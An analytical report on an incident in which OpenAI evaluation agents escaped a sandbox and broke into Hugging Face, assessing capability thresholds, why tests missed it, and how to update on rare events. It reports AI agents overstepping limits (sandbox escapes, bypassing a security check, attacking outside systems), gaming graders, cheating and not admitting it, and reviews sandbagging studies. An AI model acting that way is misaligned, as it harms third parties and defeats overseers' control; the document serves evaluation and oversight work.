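| Zero-day | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Not shown | The known zero-days were in two pieces of software |
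| Zero-day | No human intervention | Shown | No person directed the attack |
| Strategy | End-to-end | Shown | Agents went from a sealed sandbox to private data |
| Strategy | Novel | Shown, by the framework's own examples | Agents used zero-days nobody had supplied |
| Strategy | "hardened targets" | Shown, if OpenAI described the target correctly | No independent assessment of the defences |
| Strategy | High-level goal only | Shown | Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face |

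#### The zero-day condition

The phrase "all severity levels" makes more sense as a requirement that the model can exploit flaws of the most severe class than as a literal demand for examples of mild flaws as well. A model that can exploit the worst flaws is hardly less dangerous for ignoring minor ones. The agents used zero-days to run commands on Hugging Face's live systems and to gain administrator access to OpenAI's software service, which are serious results on any ordinary scale.

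But someone could still insist on a flaw in the kernel, the core of an operating system, because such a flaw gives an attacker control of the whole machine. OpenAI describes one such attack during the 19 July intrusion into its own servers. The agents adapted a flaw that was already public, so it was not a zero-day. Without a definition of the levels, it remains unclear whether a kernel flaw is required.

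The evidence more clearly fails the requirement for "many" systems. OpenAI identifies zero-days in two pieces of software that the agents attacked on the way, its own installation service and Hugging Face's data-processing system. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the maker of the installation service had published fixes for eight flaws credited to OpenAI. But all eight were in one product, and OpenAI says that its models found some of them during the review that followed.

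It is also unclear whether Hugging Face counts as a "critical" system. The framework's description of the relevant harm mentions attacks on military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure, so OpenAI's research servers might qualify more easily than a website for sharing AI models.

A supporter of the Critical rating could answer that a model able to break two unfamiliar products in a few days could probably break many more. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about targets the model never tried, and the break-in alone cannot confirm it.

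#### The strategy condition

The strategy condition fits the event much better. The agents escaped their sandbox, chose a target, broke in, widened their access and took private data, and no person planned any of it. Hugging Face described the intrusion as AI-driven "end to end" before anyone knew where it came from.

OpenAI's technical report can support either answer to the question of whether the strategy was novel. It describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It also states that the agents behaved much like human attackers working together, and that such groups "do not rewrite the rules" of breaking into computers. If "novel" means a kind of attack that security experts had never imagined, the strategy probably was not novel.

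OpenAI's framework sets a lower bar than that. Its examples of novel operations involve new zero-days or new ways of controlling compromised machines. The agents used new zero-days and improvised their own ways of controlling the servers they had taken over. OpenAI also concluded in its first disclosure that advanced models can find "novel attack paths" in real systems without seeing the source code.

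The condition about goals needs more care, because nobody gave the agents the goal of attacking anyone outside the evaluation. They had a narrow task and a rule about how to do it. Many had already worked out the flag but inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that a grader would check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so these agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

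On the natural reading, the condition concerns how much guidance a model needs, and these agents needed even less than a general instruction to attack. Their task was easier in one respect than that of the criminal in the waterworks example, who wants to get into one particular network, because the agents could go wherever they found an opening. Still, they chose Hugging Face for the data they expected it to hold, not because it looked weak, and they got in.

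#### Why High might not be enough

OpenAI could argue that the break-in fits its High threshold just as well. A model reaches High if it automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The research model did both. High does not require novelty, its targets need only be "reasonably" hardened, and it does not specify how general the attacker's instructions must be.

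So the choice between the levels depends mostly on how strong Hugging Face's defences were and how new the attack was. The framework's general definitions offer some help. High capabilities increase existing risks, while Critical ones create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI called the incident unprecedented in its first public statement, so the company would find it hard to argue that the model had only increased an existing risk.

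On the public record, the research model working in large numbers probably met the strategy condition, but the break-in does not show that it met the zero-day condition. The least certain part of this judgement is how strong Hugging Face's defences were. Evidence that they were poor for a company of its kind would make High the better description.

### The public dispute

Outside critics reached a similar view within days, when much less was known. Nolan (2026) put the question to several of them in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, a Fortune article published on 25 July. Under the framework, a Critical finding would have required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

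Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it "looks awfully like" the model had met the Critical criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have suitable safeguards before going further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought a plain reading of the framework led to the same conclusion. He cited the fact that the model had worked independently over a weekend and used several zero-days together.

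Johnson also identified the best textual reason to doubt that the model met the zero-day condition. The phrase "all severity levels" might require a more serious class of flaw than those the agents used, such as one giving control of the kernel. This is a good objection, but the strategy condition doesn't mention severity, so even if Johnson is right, OpenAI would still have to explain why the model was not Critical.

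Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the event did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works. He described the flaw that let the agents out as being in OpenAI's code, but it has since turned out to be in another company's software that OpenAI was running. This error hardly affects his argument, since a zero-day in a widely sold product is at least as relevant to the threshold as one in OpenAI's own code.

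Calvin's description of the model as "internally deployed" is more open to challenge. OpenAI says that only a few staff used the model, for research, and that the company never intended to release it. Under the framework's coverage rules, an unreleased research model may fall outside the ordinary procedure for capability findings. That could explain why OpenAI did not have to issue a finding, but it would not show that the model lacked the capability.

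#### What OpenAI has said about the model's level

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the Critical standard. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. Three days later, in an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI promised to take the completed review to its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework.

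On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High and not Critical. The statement doesn't mention the research model, though "previous models" could be read to include it. The announcement was mainly about Astra, and on 18 August OpenAI presented the break-in and Astra's possible rating as separate developments.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that the investigation and repairs have been subject to review through its safety governance, but it gives no level for the research model. It appears not to have published one since.

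By then the decision had less practical effect on that model. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it and of models derived from it on 25 July, which was already much of what a Critical finding would have required. Outsiders would still learn from the finding how OpenAI interprets "novel" and "hardened", and whether a thousand cooperating copies count as one model. Those questions will come up again with any model that can do similar things.

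### The argument over long-range autonomy

The break-in also revived an older dispute about different safeguards. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to receive a High rating for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of such models. Critics including the Midas Project said OpenAI had failed to put them in place.

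According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

The critics' reading is closer to the framework's text, though OpenAI's has a sensible rationale. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column where OpenAI describes the risk, which is that a model might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring and so weaken the company's control over every other danger. If the safeguards exist to deal with that risk, it makes sense to require them only when the risk is present. But the next column, which sets out the safeguard itself, doesn't include that condition. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High or Critical in any main area.

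OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. The definition includes social engineering, or manipulating people to gain access, "when needed". The break-in is very close to the cyberattack example, since it lasted several days and no human directed it.

Two features of the event slightly complicate the match with the definition. The work passed from agent to agent, so no single agent carried out the whole attack, although some ran for days. The agents also did not need to deceive anyone at Hugging Face. One proposed sending a dataset's owner a polite email asking for access, and flagged this as an ethical concern, but another rejected the idea. The definition requires social engineering only where an attack depends on it, so its absence doesn't count against the match.

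Johnson told Fortune that the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy". Later reports support his claim about the research model. They don't settle the February argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model that took no part in the attack. They are also weaker evidence of autonomy in Sol, whose agents mostly built on what others had found.

Even under OpenAI's narrower reading, the only open question for the research model is whether its use amounted to large-scale internal deployment. A small number of employees used it, but the ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents from several models, and the research model powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The framework does not specify whether scale means the number of people using a model or the number of copies running.

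## Finding out whether, and why, the tests missed it

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* on 9 July 2026, two days before agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. It rates GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity but not Critical, because in tests the model could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. The break-in therefore looks like a failure of testing, but an assessor should confirm that the tests failed before looking for the cause. The tests may already have shown the ability the break-in required, or the developer may have tested a different model from the one that broke in.

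### Epoch AI's argument that the ability was already known

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, argues that the models' ability should have surprised nobody. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cited several independent benchmarks in which frontier models with their safeguards off had found flaws in real software and used them to break into realistic systems. These were ExploitGym (the evaluation the agents were taking), the similar ExploitBench, the simulated networks of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and two sets of tests by the security company Irregular.

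On this reading, the surprise was that the models chose to attack, that OpenAI failed to contain them, and perhaps that the rating did not reflect what the tests had shown. Whether this reading is right depends on what each benchmark measured.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a known flaw and an input that triggers it, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It also turns off the standard defences by default. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours, and still solved 45 of those with the defences on.

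The strongest support for Epoch AI comes from results that ExploitGym counts as failures, in which agents captured the flag by using a different flaw from the one in the task. This happened in 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 captures and 90 of the 210 by GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor. Some of those flaws may have been publicly known, but Wang and colleagues found cases in which an agent judged the supplied flaw useless and searched for new ones.

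Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, kept the defences on. They used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gave the model the official fix for each, which shows where the flaw is. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of them to the point of running its own code. OpenAI said Sol matched Mythos Preview on this benchmark with about a third of the output, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. But the benchmark's target is one program on one machine, with no network to move through.

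AISI's simulations do include a network. Sol completed one of them, a 32-step attack on a simulated company called The Last Ones, in 7 of 10 attempts. It never completed a second simulation with more security measures, though it came within two steps of the end three times. Epoch AI's statement that Sol could "consistently" take over the network is therefore somewhat too strong. The model also starts with access to the simulated network, which nobody is defending. At Hugging Face, agents had to get in first, and a security team eventually removed them.

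Irregular's tests most closely resemble the break-in. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which gives the model a goal to achieve against a current, real product, with no planted flaws and no hint about where to look. Sol met the goal in 19 of 197 challenges. It found zero-days in a widely used database system and in current mobile phones, and it escaped a sandbox when told to. It solved 7 of Irregular's 11 longer attack scenarios at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of attempts on average. Irregular concluded that Sol was still unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish.

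So these benchmarks had shown most of the separate skills the attack needed, but none had shown a model combining them against a real, defended company. Epoch AI claimed only that frontier models could succeed at this kind of attack, and Irregular's results support that. A model that gets into one real product in ten is dangerous when hundreds of copies can look for an opening, but the evidence would not have justified predicting that a particular agent would get in.

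#### The model that nobody outside had tested

Epoch AI wrote before METR had worked out what each model did. Sol's small part in the attack is consistent with its test results. But OpenAI appears not to have published any scores from before the break-in for the research model, which carried out most of the attack. Outsiders cannot test that model because OpenAI has deactivated it.

Scores for a related model are a poor substitute for scores from the model itself. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model, including the version AISI had tested earlier, had completed before. An assessor who had only the older result would have blamed the test for missing an ability that the tested version may not have had.

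#### Tests that no threshold depended on

OpenAI had run several of the benchmarks that Epoch AI cites, but had set no indicative thresholds for ExploitGym or ExploitBench, which it lists as "informational". The only cybersecurity test it lists for the Critical level is VulnLMP, an internal evaluation in which the model searches for flaws in hardened, widely used software over several days. Sol found promising flaws and gained partial control of some programs, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence against a Critical rating.

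VulnLMP suits the zero-day condition in OpenAI's definition of Critical, but it is a much weaker test of the strategy condition, which the break-in probably met. OpenAI lists no test of its own for that condition, and it had set no score in advance for Sol on AISI's networks that would have required it to reconsider. Better tests alone would not have fixed this, because the fault was in how OpenAI connected tests to thresholds. In June, OpenAI itself had warned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

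There had also been signs of the propensity. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. And when AISI accidentally gave Sol an impossible cybersecurity task, the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but Sol was attacking systems outside a test that could not be solved, as many of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in probably were.

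### Why a test can miss an ability

Real disagreements between scores and behaviour have several common causes, and more than one may apply. Most leave traces in the test records.

#### Too little computing power or time

Most tests stop an agent after a fixed time or a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Harder tasks need more tokens, so a limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could reliably complete cybersecurity tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

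AISI and Irregular had earlier compared token budgets on their private tests, in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, although a full evaluation needs many runs.

A score that is still rising when the test stops is a sign that the time limit is too low. Wang and colleagues extended their limit from two hours to six for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after half an hour, with about 15 tasks solved, while Mythos Preview was still solving new ones after two hours and never clearly levelled off. The original limit was therefore too short for Mythos Preview. A limit that suited last year's models can become too low in the same way without anyone noticing.

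A bigger budget doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing whether an attack succeeds. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance on more general tasks plateaus in longer runs, and that making many attempts is of limited use if the agent can't tell which answer is right. This second limit matters less in hacking, where an agent can usually tell whether an attempt worked.

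*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a way to choose between one long run and many short ones, by comparing the gain from a longer run with the gain from more independent attempts. The best of ten attempts will beat a single attempt with odds of ten to one, and each further tenfold increase in attempts brings the same advantage again. Agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but their gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank. Once that gain falls below the gain from making ten times as many attempts, the evaluator should spend the remaining budget on fresh attempts.

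OpenAI let Sol work on VulnLMP for days with a great deal of computation, so limited resources are unlikely to explain its result.

#### A weak scaffold

A model with the skill to finish a task may still fail because it loses track of what it has found or lacks a tool it needs. Lee and Brumley measured this by running the same models in a plain shared scaffold and in the coding tools their makers sell. In the plain scaffold, GPT-5.5 gained partial control through one browser flaw, and in OpenAI's tool it went further and used that flaw to run its own code.

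That was the only time any of the eight public models got that far, in any scaffold. Lee and Brumley concluded that better scaffolding mostly saved time and money. So, at least on tasks like these, a weak scaffold may well explain a narrow failure but is unlikely to explain a large gap. Evaluators can check by rerunning the failed tasks in the best scaffold they can get. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its long-term comparisons, and acknowledges that this makes models look less capable.

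#### Refusals and giving up

If a scorer counts refusals as failures, the score partly measures the model's willingness to answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, has an indicative threshold of 80%. GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as failures and 83.8% when they counted as successes, so the scoring rule determined whether it was above or below the threshold. The true figure lies somewhere between the two scores.

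Filters outside the model can have an even larger effect. GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's filters off. When the filters were on, they blocked every attempt that used ordinary prompts.

Refusals are easy to find in transcripts, but a model that gives up is harder to spot. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. In the transcripts, the newer model often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unusable. It may have been less able to exploit the flaws or less willing to keep trying. Refusals don't explain the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had already reduced them in the models that took part.

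#### A benchmark that is too easy or has leaked

Once a model solves nearly every task in a benchmark, the benchmark can't measure how much more the model can do. OpenAI replaced its old hacking puzzles with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, had rarely solved. By July, Sol scored 96.7% on them. AISI has the same problem with its set of shorter tasks. Only six of them take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even on a restricted budget, so AISI couldn't tell how far beyond those tasks the model's limit lay.

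A typical sign that a test is too easy is that an old model and a clearly better new one get almost the same score. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on two of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI suspected that the tests had become too easy for the difference to mean anything.

Leaked answers push scores up, so they can't directly explain why a model did more than its score suggested. But they can hide progress, because a new model will look no better than an old one if both have seen the answers. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives this as part of its reason for testing real products, since many older benchmarks rely on flaws that people have already documented and explained in public.

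FrontierCyber is still hard enough to measure further progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, a later OpenAI model, solved 39% of the Hard challenges and Sol 17%, and that neither solved any in the Elite group. Irregular's earlier assessment had put Sol's rate on Hard challenges at 5%. Comparing Astra's 39% with that older figure would greatly exaggerate the improvement, because Irregular changed the benchmark between the two assessments.

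#### Recognising the test, or failing on purpose

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. It might also deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team studied the models' answers and internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably identify which ones were sandbagging.

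The auditors had more success in recovering the hidden ability. Better prompts did not work reliably, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it is a poor way to tell which models are underperforming on purpose. That matters much less for someone judging a capability threshold. If one demonstration makes a model score much higher, the original score was probably too low, whatever the reason, because one example is unlikely to teach a model the whole skill. However, people had trained these models to underperform, and a model that had learned to do so by itself might be harder to restore.

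The evidence about Sol is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly and found no drop in accuracy. In 16% of samples, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This could mean that Sol noticed tests less often, or only that it wrote about them less often. In one of Apollo's assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples.

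OpenAI also looked for reasoning about grading and monitoring, and found much more of it in some artificial tests than in replays of real conversations. Replays are therefore a useful check on formal tests. If a model does better in replays than in a formal test of the same skill, it may have recognised the test.

There is little reason to think the agents in the Hugging Face case were hiding their ability, since they attacked because they were trying to pass the test.

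#### Cheating that corrupts the score

When a model breaks the rules to solve a task, how the evaluator scores that attempt can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

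Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time. Models did not consistently admit this when asked, and they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.

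Counting a cheat as a failure prevents cheating from inflating the score, but it can discard evidence of skill, such as the waterworks model's takeover of the test computer or the flags that ExploitGym agents captured through the wrong flaw. An evaluator can keep this evidence by separately recording what the model achieved while breaking the rules.

Much of the Hugging Face mismatch falls under this heading. ExploitGym scores whether an agent used a specified flaw to get a flag, so an agent could have broken into a company without scoring any points.

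#### Several agents pooling their results

ExploitGym tests each agent alone and gives it one attempt. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks under the two-hour limit, the most of any single model. All the models together solved 239 when Wang and colleagues included the six-hour runs. The models did not cooperate, and part of the difference comes from the extra time. Agents that share what they find could do even better, because one can continue from where another got stuck, but they could also do worse by getting in each other's way. At Hugging Face, the agents sometimes helped and sometimes hindered each other.

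OpenAI's VulnLMP lets a model pursue many lines of investigation at once, so the test for Critical wasn't limited to a single agent. But OpenAI designed that arrangement, whereas the agents in July organised themselves. Logs in which one agent uses another's discoveries are the clearest sign that testing single agents was too narrow. To measure the effect of working together, evaluators could give the same total budget to one agent, to a group working separately and to a group that can communicate.

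#### Tasks shorter than real use

Some behaviour appears only after a model has been working for a long time and has run into obstacles. A test that lasts an hour can't show what the model will do on the second day. This is a different problem from a small budget, because the tasks are too short and the model may finish all of them within the limit. If the event happened further into a run than any test had gone, short tasks are the first cause to suspect. OpenAI had met a clear case of this before the break-in became public.

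### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the day before the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It describes an internal model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods, and which had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored its use. During that use, the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured.

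In one case, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to prevent this, but the model spent about an hour finding a way out and then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it.

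In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that it wasn't allowed to see, and tried to get them. When a security check blocked it, it found a way past the check and told the user that it was doing so.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole session rather than each action separately, and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

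#### What the episode showed about ability and about propensity

The escape is good evidence of ability, because the model found a weakness in a real sandbox and OpenAI doesn't mention anyone helping it. The contest entry is evidence of a different ability, since people trying to set records adopted the idea. That ability is relevant to OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which an assessor thinking only about security might not check.

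It is harder to tell whether the model was more capable of escaping than earlier ones. According to OpenAI, earlier models did not find a way out and gave up on submitting the entry. They may have lacked the skill, or they may have stopped before using it. These explanations are hard to separate because persistence is partly an ability (working coherently for hours) and partly a propensity (continuing after being blocked). In a fair comparison, testers would tell the new model and an older one to escape from the same sandbox and give them equal time. If the older model also escaped, that would mean the tests had missed a change in propensity, not a new skill.

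Publishing against instructions was a matter of propensity, though the case is slightly ambiguous because the model had two conflicting sets of instructions. The second case is clearer because the model had identified that a security check blocked it and worked around the check anyway.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and describing what happened. He objected that the company had mainly become better at catching the behaviour and had left the motive in place. He also doubted that forgetting instructions was the real problem. OpenAI did report that the training on instructions kept the model aligned over longer runs. But the replay tested how many bad actions the safeguards caught, which is little evidence of how often the model still attempts them, so his objection stands.

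OpenAI paused the model because of what it was inclined to do. In its account, the company does not discuss whether the escape should also change its estimate of what the model was able to do. That question matters more for a capability threshold, and the Hugging Face break-in soon raised it again on a much larger scale.

The table lists the possible causes of a mismatch, with the sign that points to each and a way to check it.

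| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested a different model or version | The model that acted has no scores of its own | Test the exact version that acted |
| Too little computing power or time | Scores are still rising at the limit | Raise the budget until scores level off |
| Weak scaffold | The agent loses track of its findings or lacks a tool | Rerun failed tasks in the best available scaffold |
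| Refusals or giving up | Transcripts end in a refusal or an early stop | Use a version that rarely refuses; score refusals both ways |
| Benchmark too easy or leaked | Old and new models score almost the same | Use new, harder tasks with no published answers |
| Test recognition or deliberate failure | The model does worse when the situation looks like a test | Replay real use; train on one correct demonstration |
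| Cheating | The score depends heavily on how cheating counts | Read the transcripts; record what the cheating achieved |
| Pooled results | Agents use one another's discoveries | Compare single, separate and communicating agents on equal budgets |
| Tasks too short | The event came later in a run than any test had gone | Test on tasks as long as those in real use |

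## How much one observation should change the estimate

An event that plainly meets every part of a threshold's wording needs no statistics, because it is an instance of what the threshold describes. Most events only suggest that a model has a wider ability, and an assessor has to decide how strongly each one does so. That depends mostly on how many attempts there were and how many failed.

### What a run of failures rules out

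Suppose the waterworks developer gives its model the same hard break-in exercise 300 times, and the model fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the model has a chance p of succeeding on each one, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n.

The developer can then ask how large p could be before 300 straight failures became surprising. Statisticians usually use a cutoff of a 5% chance, which gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is large, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

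If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, the upper bound on its success rate is 1%, meaning that this is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well. The true rate may be zero, but a model with a 1% success rate would succeed about 10,000 times in a million uses. Failing every attempt in a fairly large test is therefore compatible with many later successes. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million failed attempts, which is impractical for a task that lasts hours.

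The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. If the model had a poor scaffold, the 300 failures only bound its success rate with that scaffold. If the developer ran 300 different exercises once each, the bound applies to the average success rate across exercises of that kind. The model could still be good at one unusual kind of break-in that the set left out.

### Many attempts, and agents that share results

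If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is about 10% in a hundred attempts, about 63% in a thousand, and about 95% in three thousand.

This formula stops working when agents share what they find. If a break-in has three stages and an agent has a one in ten chance of getting through each, an agent working alone has a one in a thousand chance of completing all three. The chance that at least one of 90 such agents gets in is only about 9%. If the agents instead pass on their progress, with 30 of them working on each stage in turn, the chance that at least one of the 30 gets through a given stage is about 96%, and the chance that the group gets through all three is about 88%. The agents are no more skilled than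 before, but none has to repeat a stage that another has finished.

Additional attempts also help less when their outcomes depend on one another. If only one network in ten has a flaw the model could exploit, a thousand attempts on one network cannot raise the chance of success above 10%. Agents that read one another's messages may all adopt the same mistaken idea.

Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and shared their results, so an assessor can't work out one agent's success rate by applying the formula backwards from the number of agents.

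### The o3 kernel experiment

An experiment from May 2025 is useful here because Heelan, who ran it, published the number of runs. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes finding a zero-day in the Linux kernel with o3, then a new OpenAI model. The flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan gave the model no scaffold or tools, only a prompt containing the code to examine.

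Willison (2025) reported that Heelan ran the same prompt 100 times on code with a flaw he already knew about, and o3 found that flaw in 8 runs. In another 100 runs with more code in the prompt, o3 found the new flaw once. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, so he had to pick out the real discovery from many worthless reports.

If the known flaw's true rate was 8%, a tester who stopped after 10 runs would have had a 43% chance of missing it. At a rate of 1%, 10 runs would miss the new flaw 90% of the time, and 100 runs would miss it 37% of the time. The 1% figure is very uncertain, because one success in 100 runs is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

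The *o3 and o4-mini system card* records that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated o3 below High in cybersecurity. Heelan's discovery doesn't show that this rating was wrong, because one route to High is to automate both finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice, whereas o3 had found one flaw in code that an expert chose for it. The discovery did show that a model rated below High could occasionally do something that, as far as Heelan knew, no one had publicly reported before.

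#### Which events come to light

Someone who pointed o3 at a different program and found nothing had little reason to write about it. Heelan reported his own failed runs, but nobody can count everyone else's. Because of this selection effect, the events an assessor hears about are not a fair sample of what happened.

Selection can make a fluke look like strong evidence. Suppose there are 50 unrelated feats that would each impress people, and a fairly weak model has a 2% chance of managing each one by luck. It then has about a 64% chance of managing at least one. An assessor who considers only the chance of the particular feat observed will arrive at 2% and be very impressed. A better measure is the chance that some feat at least as striking would come to light.

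Selective reporting can also make some events look rarer than they are. A criminal who finds a zero-day with a model's help will keep quiet about it, and a company may treat an embarrassing event as an ordinary fault. So the public record contains too many lucky successes among the events people like to announce, and too few of the events they prefer to hide.

### Updating an estimate with Bayes' rule

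Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence. It needs three inputs:

- the prior, which is the probability the assessor gave to the model being above the threshold before learning of the event;
- the probability that the event would happen if the model were above the threshold;
- the probability that it would happen if the model were below.

The calculation is easiest in odds. The assessor converts the prior to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the second input divided by the third. This gives the posterior odds, which the assessor can convert back into a probability.

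The figures here are invented. Before its model takes over the test computer, the waterworks developer puts the probability that the model is above the threshold at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. It thinks a model above the threshold would have a 50% chance of taking over the computer during the tests, and a model below it a 2% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 50 / 2 = 25. Multiplying the prior odds by 25 gives posterior odds of 25 to 4, or a probability of about 86%.

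Someone then checks the logs and finds that staff had run the tests far more often than the developer realised. With that many runs, even a weaker model would have had a 0.3 chance of taking over the computer at least once. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7, and the posterior probability is about 29%, so an event that had looked close to decisive now barely changes the estimate.

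A developer could misuse this argument, because extra runs also give a stronger model more chances. The 0.5 can stay the same only if something other than the number of runs limits the stronger model, such as whether the computer had an exploitable flaw. Suppose instead that 0.5 and 0.02 are the chances for one round of testing, and that the staff ran 18 independent rounds. A weaker model would then have a probability of about 0.3 of succeeding at least once, and a stronger one would almost certainly succeed. The likelihood ratio is about 3.3 and the posterior probability is 45%.

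Even that calculation uses only the fact that the takeover happened at least once. If the logs record exactly one takeover in the 18 rounds, that is strong evidence against a 50% success rate, which would produce about nine. An assessor who hears about the success but not the 17 failures could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

The prior matters as well. The table gives the posterior probability for three priors and the three likelihood ratios from the example.

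| Prior | One round of tests (ratio 25) | Many runs that help both models (ratio 3.3) | Many runs that help only the weaker model (ratio 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 15% | 8% |
| 20% | 86% | 45% | 29% |
| 50% | 96% | 77% | 63% |

#### The records behind the inputs

Two people who disagree about an event can use the calculation to find which input they disagree about. They then need records to settle it.

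The assessor should base the prior on the planned tests and on what later emerged about earlier models with similar scores. The prior must leave out the event, or the assessor will count it twice. To estimate how often a model below the threshold would produce the event, the assessor needs logs of every attempt, including failures, with the computing budget for each. The best check is to give the same tools, time and opportunities to an older model that the developer is confident is below the threshold.

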